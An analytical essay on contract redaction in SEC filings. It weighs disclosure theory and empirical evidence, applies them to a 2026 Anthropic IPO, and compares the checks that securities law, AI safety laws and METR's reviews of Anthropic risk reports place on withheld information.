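Once its shares trade, a company can often keep material information secret for a time. Nasdaq's rules generally require prompt disclosure of important news but allow a delay if the company can keep the matter confidential and disclosure would harm a legitimate business aim. The company must be more careful about whom it tells.

Regulation FD, the SEC's rule on selective disclosure, bars a listed company from giving material information privately to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. Anthropic could tell the government first because the rule doesn't cover officials acting in their official capacity. Warning Amazon or Google, which run cloud systems that may need protecting, would be more delicate because both own Anthropic shares. The rule allows Anthropic to warn them privately if they expressly agree to keep the information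 confidential.

When a company withholds information, insider-trading law restricts trading by everyone who knows it. In the 1960s the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur found a rich ore deposit in Ontario and kept quiet while it bought the surrounding land. A federal appeals court accepted that the company had a good reason for its silence, but held that insiders who bought shares before the announcement had broken the law.

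This rule applies even when classified information is involved. Joseph Nacchio, the former head of the telephone company Qwest, sold $52 million of shares in 2001 while he knew the company would probably miss its targets. At his trial he wanted to show that he had expected classified contracts to make up the difference. Appeals judges reasoned that having undisclosed good news doesn't excuse trading on undisclosed bad news, and his conviction stood.

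The cryptography finding could also have moved other prices. A researcher who used it to bet against a bank's shares might be liable for misusing an employer's secret, even if they owned no Anthropic shares. The STOCK Act of 2012 applies similar limits to members of Congress and federal employees. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin is generally a commodity, so the commodities regulator's fraud rule would apply to anyone who traded on advance knowledge of the statement's wording.

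The company faces the same limit when it sells its own shares. Anthropic has large computing bills ahead and may well need to raise more money. If it holds a material secret that it can't safely describe, it may be able to stay silent for months, but it can't safely sell new shares to the public during that time.

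## What redaction costs investors: theory and evidence

A company that redacts a contract declares the missing terms immaterial, and outsiders can't check that claim for each term. Economists can test it across many companies by comparing the shares of companies that redact with those of companies that don't. They also have a theory of why an honest company might withhold information and how investors should interpret its decision to do so.

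### Why silence looks like bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller gains nothing by withholding information. As Verrecchia explains in *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), a rational buyer assumes the seller is hiding something unfavourable and keeps lowering the offer until the seller would rather disclose the information.

Suppose a company's value can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and its managers can prove the value at no cost. If every company stayed silent, investors would pay the average, 0.5, so companies worth more than that would disclose. The companies still silent would then be worth 0.25 on average, and those worth more than 0.25 would disclose too. This continues until every company has disclosed, except perhaps one worth nothing.

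Real companies plainly keep some things back. In 1983 Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, showed that silence can survive if disclosure has a cost, such as the help it gives to rivals. If that cost is c, a company worth x is worth only x − c after disclosing. A silent company sells for the average value of all the silent companies. If these are the companies worth less than some threshold t, the average is t/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so:

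t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

This holds for costs up to 0.5. Above that, no company discloses.

| Cost of disclosure | Which companies stay silent | Price of a silent company | Disclosure cost, averaged over all companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None to price | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those worth less than 0.2 (a fifth) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | Those worth less than 0.5 (half) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
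| 0.5 | All | 0.5 | 0 |

Investors in this model don't lose on average. When disclosure costs 0.1, they pay 0.1 for silent companies, which are worth 0.1 on average. But an investor who buys a company worth 0.02 overpays by 0.08, and one who buys a company worth 0.18 underpays by the same amount.

The last column supports allowing secrecy. At a cost of 0.1, companies lose 0.08 on average, or 16% of their average value, just to distinguish themselves from worse companies. They would be better off if they could all promise in advance to say nothing. Verrecchia points out that such promises are often better than deciding case by case. But the model includes only companies' value and leaves out the benefit to everyone else when share prices direct money to better businesses.

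Managers can also stay silent when disclosure costs nothing, if investors aren't sure that the managers know anything. Suppose company values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only half of all managers know what their company is worth. The rest have nothing to disclose. An informed manager stays silent if the company is worth less than the average silent company. That threshold is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so about two-fifths of informed managers can withhold bad news because investors can't distinguish them from managers who have no news.

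A company can't hide information this way by redacting a contract, because the brackets show that something is missing. It can do so by not filing the contract or by writing vaguely. The theory therefore suggests worrying less about redactions than about omissions nobody can see.

### What the model leaves out

Most importantly, the model leaves out the rule that a company may not lawfully redact a material term. The secret in the model is the value of the whole company, and nothing could be more material. If every company followed the rule, redactions would hide only details that don't affect share prices, and investors could ignore them. Researchers can test whether redactions are this harmless by looking at how a company's shares trade after it files a redacted contract.

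The model also assumes that disclosure costs the same whatever the news. In practice, a lab with an unusually cheap chip contract has more to lose by publishing the price than a lab paying the market rate, so a redaction could be a sign of good news. Verrecchia warns that results in this field depend heavily on the assumptions. In one of his own versions, the cost arises only because a rival responds to good news by producing more. In that version, investors and the rival both treat silence as bad news, and every company ends up disclosing.

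Verrecchia considers the "thorniest problem" in the early work to be a different assumption, that managers want to raise today's share price even at the expense of future profits. Long-term shareholders are unlikely to want that. The assumption fits an IPO better than most situations because the company and often its early investors are about to sell shares at today's price.

### Investors notice the gaps

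Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, examined trading in the shares of companies that had the SEC's permission to redact contracts. Dealers quote a higher price for selling a share than for buying it, and they widen the gap when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do. Verrecchia and Weber found that the part of the gap due to this fear grew when companies redacted. Investors also traded the shares less, and large orders moved the price more.

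They found that companies in competitive industries were more likely to redact, which suggests that they feared rivals. Loss-making companies were also more likely to redact, which might suggest that they had something to hide, although a struggling company may also have more to fear from competitors. Companies issuing long-term debt were less likely to redact, presumably because lenders want to see the terms.

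*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) provides the most relevant evidence for an IPO. It summarises Boone's study, with Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson, of 2,199 companies that went public from 1996 to 2011. About 40% had redacted at least one material agreement, typically to hide prices, specifications, deadlines or milestone payments. These companies were younger than the others, spent more on research and were more likely to have venture capital backing.

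The redacting companies took 13 days longer on average to go public and sold their shares more cheaply. Shares usually rise on their first day of trading, which means the company could have charged more. The average rise in the sample was about 21%, and the researchers estimated that redaction added about seven percentage points, after allowing for other influences. A company selling $100 million of shares would give up roughly $7 million as a result.

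The researchers can't be sure that redaction caused all of this. Young companies that spend heavily on research are hard to value even when they publish every contract, and statistical controls may not fully account for that. But share prices after the IPO fit the researchers' explanation. The redacting companies' shares had more company-specific volatility for three years, and the difference had disappeared by the fourth, when investors had seen enough results to need the contracts less.

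A low offering price costs the company and any shareholders selling in the IPO. The discount gives investors who buy at that price some compensation for not knowing the redacted terms, but it doesn't help those who buy on the stock exchange later on the first day of trading, after the price has risen.

### Guarding an advantage

Boone and her co-authors found that redacting companies were more profitable and increased their sales faster than others in their industries over the three years after the IPO. Insiders at these companies also sold their shares more slowly than insiders elsewhere. Insiders who knew that the hidden terms were bad would have had reason to sell quickly, although founders may keep their shares for many other reasons.

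Floros, Johnson and Zhao (2025), in *Redaction as Cross‐Regulatory Disclosure Avoidance*, used a change in accounting rules to get closer to the cause of redaction. The new rule, SFAS 131, made many companies split their results into more business segments, which showed rivals where they earned their money. Companies that had to report more segments then increased their redactions by more than companies whose segment count stayed the same. The increase was mostly among companies with unusually profitable segments to protect.

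Sales growth and profit margins later fell at companies that looked likely to redact more but didn't. This is some of the best evidence that secrecy gives companies real protection. Floros and colleagues found no sign that managers had redacted more to serve themselves at shareholders' expense.

Research on trade-secret law also suggests that companies disclose less when they have more to protect. Some state courts have adopted the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which lets a company stop a former employee from taking a job where they could hardly avoid using its secrets. In *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, Li, Lin and Zhang (2018) compared companies in states that adopted the doctrine at different times. Companies named fewer of their customers after courts adopted it, and the effect was stronger in industries that new competitors could easily enter.

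In *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, Glaeser (2018) used the fact that states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, at different times to study how trade secrecy affects disclosure. He also used companies' annual reports and later lawsuits to measure how much they relied on trade secrets. Companies that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information. They volunteered more information of other kinds, but not enough to make up for the loss, so investors knew less overall. A lab that withholds its chip prices while publishing long safety reports may be doing the same, though labs have other reasons to publish those reports.

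California's courts have rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which makes it harder for a lab there to stop staff from joining a rival. Li and colleagues' reasoning suggests that such a lab should gain less from hiding a training method, because departing staff may take it with them anyway. This reasoning applies less well to a contract price, which few employees know.

### Hiding trouble

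Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, used short selling to detect bad news that managers hadn't yet disclosed. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and they often know some of what managers know. The researchers removed the part of short selling that other factors could explain and treated the rest as a sign of hidden bad news. This measure predicted poor share returns, and companies that scored high on it were more likely to have overstated their accounts.

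Companies made more requests to redact in the quarter after this reading was high. The link held after the researchers controlled for competition. It was stronger where more of the chief executive's pay was tied to the shares, where lawsuits were less likely and where institutional investors monitored the company less closely.

In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022), the researchers report that companies that redacted when the reading was high later had worse profits and share returns, while those that redacted when it was low later did better. Redaction could therefore hide either a problem or an advantage. Heavy redaction also preceded a greater risk of a sudden fall in the share price, mainly when short sellers were already suspicious.

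One cited example is Tesla, which lost $955 million over two quarters in 2017 and made almost 3,000 redactions in the same period. The overlap explains why people get suspicious but proves little, because Tesla was also signing many supplier contracts as it began making a new car, which could explain the redactions. All these redactions were made under the old system, which required companies to get permission, and some companies evidently still used redaction to hide bad news.

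Insiders' trades give more direct evidence. Bao, Gong and Su (2025), in *To benefit or Signal?*, studied contracts filed between July 2008 and December 2018 and found that insiders traded on the redacted information. Their purchases were not profitable on average and seemed meant to reassure the market when the shares were doing badly. Their sales were profitable over the next six months, especially after redacted contracts for research, licences or royalties. When an insider sells before bad news, an outsider who buys at that time bears the loss.

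This doesn't necessarily conflict with Boone's finding that insiders sell slowly after an IPO in which the company redacted contracts. The later paper covers listed companies in general, while her sample covers newly public ones, at a time when insiders usually have to keep their shares for some months and selling looks particularly bad.

Some managers also redact to protect their own jobs. *Takeover Threats and Mandatory Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) reports that managers redact more when they face a possible takeover. Managers at companies with trade secrets mainly redact research contracts, which might attract a buyer looking for technology. Those who gain more personally from staying in control redact sales and licence contracts instead.

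### After companies could redact without asking

When the SEC stopped requiring companies to apply before redacting material contracts in 2019, it said it expected any harm to investors to be "minimal", as quoted in Mondaq's *New Rules for Omitting Competitively Sensitive Information in SEC Filed Material Contracts*. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) tested that expectation.

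SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023) examines contracts filed between January 2007 and April 2019 and measures how quickly share prices absorbed news over the 253 trading days after each filing. A share that rises 20% over the year, for example, might gain most of that in the first month or only near the end. Prices adjusted more slowly after redacted contracts than after complete ones. Insiders also traded more immediately after their company filed a redacted contract. Neither should happen if the missing terms are unimportant.

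The researchers then compared these results with those from after the rule change. *The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality* (Alferov, 2026) made the same comparison for the SEC's second change, which took effect in 2021 and dropped the requirement that publication would harm the company.

| | After companies could redact without applying (Thompson and colleagues) | After the competitive-harm test ended (Alferov) |
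| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of redaction | Up 23% | No increase |
| Insider trading linked to redaction | Up | Down |
| Speed at which prices absorbed news | No significant change | No significant change |

Alferov found that the increases in redaction and insider trading after 2019 shrank when the comparison covered the whole period up to the 2021 change, which weakens the evidence for them. That period also includes the first year of the pandemic, when insiders had unusual reasons to trade. The fall in insider trading after 2021 is also hard to interpret, because the SEC tightened its rules on executives' trading plans in December 2022.

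Alferov's result also suggests that the harm requirement hadn't restrained companies much. A company that wanted to hide a price could probably always find some way a rival might use it.

Counting redactions doesn't show whether companies' reasons for them changed. Han (2026) found in *The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments* that after 2019 redaction became less closely related to competition and more closely related to long, complicated filings. Companies that redacted more were also more likely to manage their later earnings through business decisions, such as cutting research to meet a profit target. One would expect this if some companies had started to redact for worse reasons, though Han's evidence is correlational.

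Auditors seem wary as well. *The Impact of Trade Secrecy Protection on Audit Pricing* (2025) examined 73,517 company-years from 2000 to 2019 and found that companies that redacted paid higher audit fees. Auditors can normally read the redacted terms, so they shouldn't need to charge more to find out what is missing. The paper attributes the higher fees to auditors treating redaction as a sign of a riskier client. The increase was smaller for the largest audit firms and for auditors who had known the client longer.

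Some redacted terms therefore did matter economically to investors. This doesn't prove that companies broke the law, because a court would judge a particular term, and slower price changes across thousands of filings show only that redacted terms matter on average.

### Whose value, and whose risk

One reading of this research is that redaction protects value that belongs to shareholders. People who buy shares in an IPO become part owners of the company's secrets, so they would also be harmed if a rival learned them. The later success of companies that redacted supports this reading, as does the decline of companies that looked likely to redact more but didn't.

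Alternatively, redaction may shift risk from people who know the terms to people who don't. An executive can sell before the hidden terms show up in the results, but an outside buyer has to guess what they are. The best support for this reading is the profitable insider sales and the poor results of companies that redacted while short sellers were betting against them.

Redacting a contract can make a company worth more but its shares harder to value. For example, secrecy might save the company $100 million but leave buyers unsure whether the contract is good or terrible. Buyers can accept that uncertainty if they pay less for the shares, and at the IPO they apparently do. They are hurt when they don't know how much less to pay, or when someone with better information sells to them later.

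The first reading seems closer to the truth for the typical redaction. Companies that redact at their IPO do better afterwards on average, which would be odd if most of them were hiding bad news. An investor can still buy into one of the exceptions, but these seem to be partly predictable. A redaction deserves more suspicion when insiders are selling or short sellers are active.

### How far this applies to a frontier lab

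SpaceX and Anthropic are far larger than almost any company in these samples, and two companies are too few for a statistical study. One licence agreement can account for most of a start-up's business, so its shares are very hard to value without the royalty rate. Anthropic's investors know far more from other sources, including its suppliers' filings, leaks and the work of dozens of analysts. Its redactions probably had a smaller percentage effect on its share price than Boone's estimate of seven points.

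On a $93.5 billion offering, a discount of seven percentage points is about $6.5 billion, and a tenth of a point is about $94 million. If hiding the price of a chip pod saved Anthropic $100 million on its next contract, a discount of about a tenth of a point would cancel the gain.

Secrecy looks more worthwhile when the company considers all its contracts together. Anthropic sold only about 5% of its equity, so the discount applied to a small part of the company, while the secrets benefited all of it. Even the $6.5 billion is only about a third of 1% of a $2 trillion valuation. Keeping every supplier's terms from rivals for several years could plausibly be worth that much.

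Anthropic's size is less reassuring given that its computing and infrastructure commitments equal about 45% of that valuation. Few companies in these studies probably had contracts so large relative to their value.

Bao, Kim and Su found the most concealment under conditions that only partly apply to a listed lab. Such a lab is an obvious target for lawsuits and has large institutional shareholders, which should discourage it from hiding bad news. But its executives own a lot of stock, and at both SpaceX and Anthropic outside shareholders have little power to remove them. Investors couldn't use short selling to judge Anthropic's redactions at the IPO, because its shares weren't yet trading, but they will be able to for the contracts it files from now on.

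The need to raise money repeatedly should also discourage labs from hiding bad news that their first investors would later discover. Boone found that redacting companies were more likely to sell more shares later, after investors had seen some results. A lab would have less reason to be open if it became profitable enough to finance itself.

Anthropic is also unusual because two of its large shareholders, Amazon and Google, are parties to its redacted contracts. The insiders in these studies are mostly a company's own executives and directors. Amazon and Google know the conversion prices and revenue targets that other shareholders can't see, so if either sold its shares, buyers would have to wonder what it knew. Insider-trading law limits how the two companies can use material information, but they can lawfully use a term that really is immaterial.

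None of these results covers the largest gaps in the labs' filings. The researchers mainly study contracts that companies filed with visible redactions, but SpaceX and Anthropic left some of their largest computing contracts out altogether. Ordinary borrowers do something similar when they file only the main loan agreement and put the lender's fees in a separate letter. If visible redactions sometimes hide information that moves share prices, unfiled contracts worth over $100 billion could hide much more. Investors would then find it harder to know how large a discount to demand.

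## Who can check what has been withheld

SEC staff can ask for the full text of a redacted contract, the banks and auditors have usually seen it, and a court can order the company to produce it. Investors have to guess at the redacted terms, and how much they benefit from other people's access depends on what those people may publish and when.

### SEC staff

SpaceX submitted its first draft on 30 March 2026, and the staff replied on 24 April with 56 comments. McKenna and Usvyatsky compare this with a Deloitte sample of 50 recent IPOs, in which the first letter averaged 22 comments and none had more than 45. SpaceX is an unusual company, though, combining rockets, satellites, a social network and an AI developer. Coinbase got 55 comments in 2020, Aramark 84 in 2013 and Alibaba 86 in 2014. SpaceX's four rounds of letters were also normal.

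The public couldn't read these letters until 13 July, a month after the shares began trading. In May, McKenna and Usvyatsky had tried to work out what the staff were asking by comparing SpaceX's private draft with its public S-1. The letters largely confirmed their inferences about user numbers, risk factors, shareholders' rights, the useful lives of equipment, and tax. But this method can't detect a question that the company answers without changing its prospectus. The staff's question about why SpaceX hadn't filed its Anthropic agreements was similarly hard to detect, because SpaceX answered it without filing them.

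Some investors wait for the letters because they have no other way to learn what the staff asked. SOC Investment Group, for example, hoped the letters would show whether the staff had raised the group's concern about the value of xAI's assets, according to Bloomberg Law.

As of 5 December, the SEC has not released its letters to Anthropic, and the 20-business-day wait runs until 17 December. The SEC often takes longer: it released those for Figma, a design-software company, eight weeks after Figma's 2025 IPO. The same delay would put Anthropic's release in mid-January. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) implies an opening price of about $111, and investors who paid it could not yet read what concerns the SEC had raised.

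The delay in releasing the letters lets the SEC staff ask blunt questions without each one making news during the offering. This is a good reason while the draft is private, but a weaker one once the company has filed publicly, because the earlier drafts are then public too. The SEC could then release the letters from completed rounds and hold back only those from unfinished ones.

Even the published letters can have gaps. A company can ask for confidential treatment under Rule 83 for parts of its replies, so a reader may learn that the staff challenged a redaction but not how the company defended it.

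### Bankers and auditors

Underwriters have a strong reason to read the complete contracts, because their defence under Section 11 depends on a careful investigation. A bank that accepted a redacted copy of a $42 billion financing agreement would struggle to call its investigation reasonable. But the bankers and their lawyers work under confidentiality agreements and don't publish their findings. If they dislike what they read, they can insist on a change to the prospectus or refuse to sell the shares, but they earn most of their fee only if the sale goes ahead.

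Auditors need the real prices and payment dates to check the accounts, and they can confirm a contract's terms directly with the other party. But their opinion covers the financial statements, not the company's choice of redactions. An auditor could conclude that Anthropic had recorded its debt to Broadcom correctly without considering whether shareholders needed to know the price of a chip pod.

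An auditor's report on a large listed company must also describe any "critical audit matters", the especially difficult judgements in the audit. But US auditing standards don't expect auditors to reveal information the company has kept private, unless they need it to explain why a matter was difficult. Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, and these are most likely to help investors as evidence in a lawsuit.

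### Courts

An investor who sues can eventually demand the full contract. The judge can allow only the lawyers and their experts to see it, so a company can't refuse simply because the terms are secret.

In 1995 Congress barred the exchange of evidence in most federal securities class actions until the judge has decided whether the complaint states a valid claim. An investor who believes that one of Google's redacted revenue targets was material may need the figure to write a convincing complaint, but can't get it through the lawsuit until the judge has accepted the complaint. Congress made the rule because lawyers had been suing companies whenever their shares fell and using the cost of searching for documents to force settlements. The rule also protects a well-chosen redaction from investors, who are the people most likely to challenge it.

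Courts are more likely than bankers or auditors to make a secret public. In the Ninth Circuit, a company that wants to seal evidence used in a motion that could decide the case must give "compelling reasons". Protecting a trade secret or current prices may qualify, but avoiding embarrassment does not. Most cases settle before a judge has to rule on sealing.

A company could also try to keep such disputes out of court with a clause requiring shareholders to arbitrate them. In September 2025 the SEC said such a clause would no longer affect its decision on whether a registration may take effect. Arbitrators can also read a full contract, but the public usually can't attend the hearing or see the evidence. Delaware, whose company law governs Anthropic, has in effect barred these clauses since 2025.

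### What AI safety laws require

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, labs can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the binding AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter. The European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act since August 2026.

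| | Permitted grounds | Explanation owed | Who holds the full text | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC redaction rule | The term is immaterial and the company keeps it private | A standard legend; a full analysis only if SEC staff ask | The company, and SEC staff if they ask | An order to amend the filing; lawsuits if the term was material |
| California SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | The character of each redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The developer, for five years | Up to $1 million per violation |
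| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | The developer, for five years | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Protecting safeguards or sensitive commercial information in the public summary | None for each removal | The developer and the EU's AI Office, except where national security law forbids it | For breaking the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

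Under the state laws, unlike the SEC rule, redactions depend on the harm that publication would do, so a lab in California may redact a trade secret from its safety report even if it is the most important fact in the report. But the lab has to explain the redaction. Under SB 53, Anthropic would have to tell readers whether a missing passage concerned, say, a training method or a security weakness, whereas it can put the same legend on every redacted SEC exhibit.

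Of these regulators, only the EU's AI Office routinely receives the full text. California leaves it with the developer. The five-year retention rule is therefore important, because an investigator can't check a redaction if the company has deleted the original.

The state penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

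The state laws may also fail to cover some important models. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which by Kaplan's account would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The legal count includes later fine-tuning, so Anthropic's own figures may not be enough to determine which models are covered. If a model is below this threshold, California's duties to publish a report on it and to explain what the report leaves out don't apply. The EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk is ten times lower.

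### Outsiders who read the full safety report

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy goes further than the state laws in one respect. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason for each. It also plans for outsiders to read the private version and say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, a check that securities law lacks.

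METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, first checked a lab's redactions in 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR staff read both the full report and the redacted one. Anthropic had cut details of how it filtered data and trained models, how its models differed between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR found the cuts justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked them all. But it asked Anthropic to summarize the hidden evidence on how far Claude Opus 4 had advanced beyond earlier models, because METR's conclusions relied on that evidence. Anthropic then described in the public version what kind of evidence it had shared.

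METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that publishing any of the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. METR had two smaller criticisms, that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that "public safety and operational security" would have been a more accurate label for another redaction than "public safety".

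A reviewer who judges only the marked redactions can miss a larger omission. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a section that had no redactions for METR to judge but relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have published that evidence. An investor faces much the same problem with a contract that a company never filed.

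With access to that evidence, METR still found an error in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model had met a threshold for automating research. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

### What the reviewer may publish

Anthropic had a veto over both of those 2026 reviews. It required one rewording, in the Opus 4.6 review, to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. In October, when Anthropic still had a veto, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported that the company had made no redactions and that the reviewers had not changed their conclusions. Even an unused veto can worry readers, because they would never see a review that the company had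 blocked.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

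METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic could remove nonpublic information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

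In its amended S-1, Anthropic warned about accelerated progress but left out its estimates. Three days later, and 13 days before the registration took effect, METR's review gave investors a much better idea of how close the company was to that acceleration. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it assessed was low.

Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers "highly capable" models, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "a very high bar". Anthropic's officers, its board or the trust that elects most of the board decide whether the redactions are significant. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's models may soon meet the capability condition, because the policy's threshold appears to be the one Anthropic warned investors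 about.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes the limits of a voluntary system. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none had the right to approve the final report. But each could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the release of its private information. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly provable nor very relevant to its assessment.

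### Giving a reason for each redaction

The SEC could adopt California's rule and make companies explain every redaction in an exhibit. The obvious objection is the cost, which would be $250,000 if a lab redacted 500 terms and a lawyer charging $1,500 an hour spent 20 minutes explaining each one. Anthropic could easily afford that, though even a smaller bill might matter to a small biotech company with one licence agreement. Companies should also have done most of the work already, in case SEC staff ask for it.

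A more serious objection is that lawyers would give "commercially sensitive" as the reason over and over. Companies can nearly always claim that a price is sensitive, so the SEC could prevent some of this by asking why investors don't need the redacted term. Anthropic might then have to say whether it had already met Google's revenue targets. Some reasons would reveal the secret itself, so the SEC would need an exception like California's for those.

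A stated reason also gives investors something to challenge. If a company withheld a target as irrelevant, falsely claiming to have already met it, a buyer of its shares could sue over that claim. But someone has to be able to compare the reason with the withheld text. METR could tell that one of Anthropic's labels was incomplete only because it had read the withheld passage.

### Publishing an independent opinion

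A company could instead pay an independent reviewer to read the unredacted contracts and state publicly whether the redacted terms were material. The reviewer wouldn't have to reveal the terms.

Few firms may be willing to check the withheld material, because an expert whose opinion is quoted in a prospectus must consent and can be liable for that part under Section 11. Credit-rating agencies were exempt until Congress removed their exemption in 2010. They then refused to let issuers quote their ratings in prospectuses for bonds backed by loans. SEC rules required those ratings, so sales of new bonds of this kind stalled, and the SEC's staff had to let issuers leave the ratings out.

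But auditors accept the same liability and charge for it, and reading a few dozen contracts is a much smaller job than auditing a company. The SEC could also limit reviewers' liability to opinions they didn't honestly hold or had no reasonable basis for, although investors would then have less protection from careless reviewers.

The company's power to choose the reviewer is harder to deal with. A reviewer who hopes for more work will hesitate to call a client's redactions unlawful, and METR's account suggests that even a nonprofit is under some of this pressure. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and gives the choice partly to the company's trust, but the trust is part of Anthropic's governance. A stock exchange could assign reviewers from an approved list and pay them with a fee charged to listed companies.

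An independent opinion would be most useful where a contract is large and the redacted term could change its value, as with Google's revenue targets or a conversion price. It would be unnecessary for minor redactions such as a delivery address. The reviewer should also see the large contracts the company chose not to file, because otherwise companies would have a new reason not to file them.

### Setting an expiry date

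The SEC could also require companies to publish redacted terms after, say, three years, unless they showed that a term still needed protection.

The SEC could let companies apply for more time to protect secrets that last much longer than that, as it does with confidential treatment orders. Disclosing a supplier's price may affect its next negotiation with every other customer, and a manufacturing specification can stay valuable for decades. Many AI secrets probably lose their value faster than most, because labs replace their chips and models every few years. A weakness that an attacker could still use should stay secret until the company has fixed it, however long that takes.

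Releasing the redacted terms late would mainly let people check whether the company had been honest, and companies that expected this check might redact less. It wouldn't help IPO buyers value their shares. Boone's results suggest that buyers would get the terms at about the time they no longer needed them.

The redacted terms would therefore have to be released early enough for buyers to sue. A buyer must generally bring a Section 11 claim within one year of discovering the problem, and never more than three years after the offering. Section 11 claims over Anthropic's IPO will expire in November 2029. If its redacted terms became public after five years, which is how long California makes developers keep the originals, a buyer who found a material term would be two years too late to sue under Section 11. Releasing the terms after two years would leave time to sue, but more of the prices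 would still be useful to rivals.
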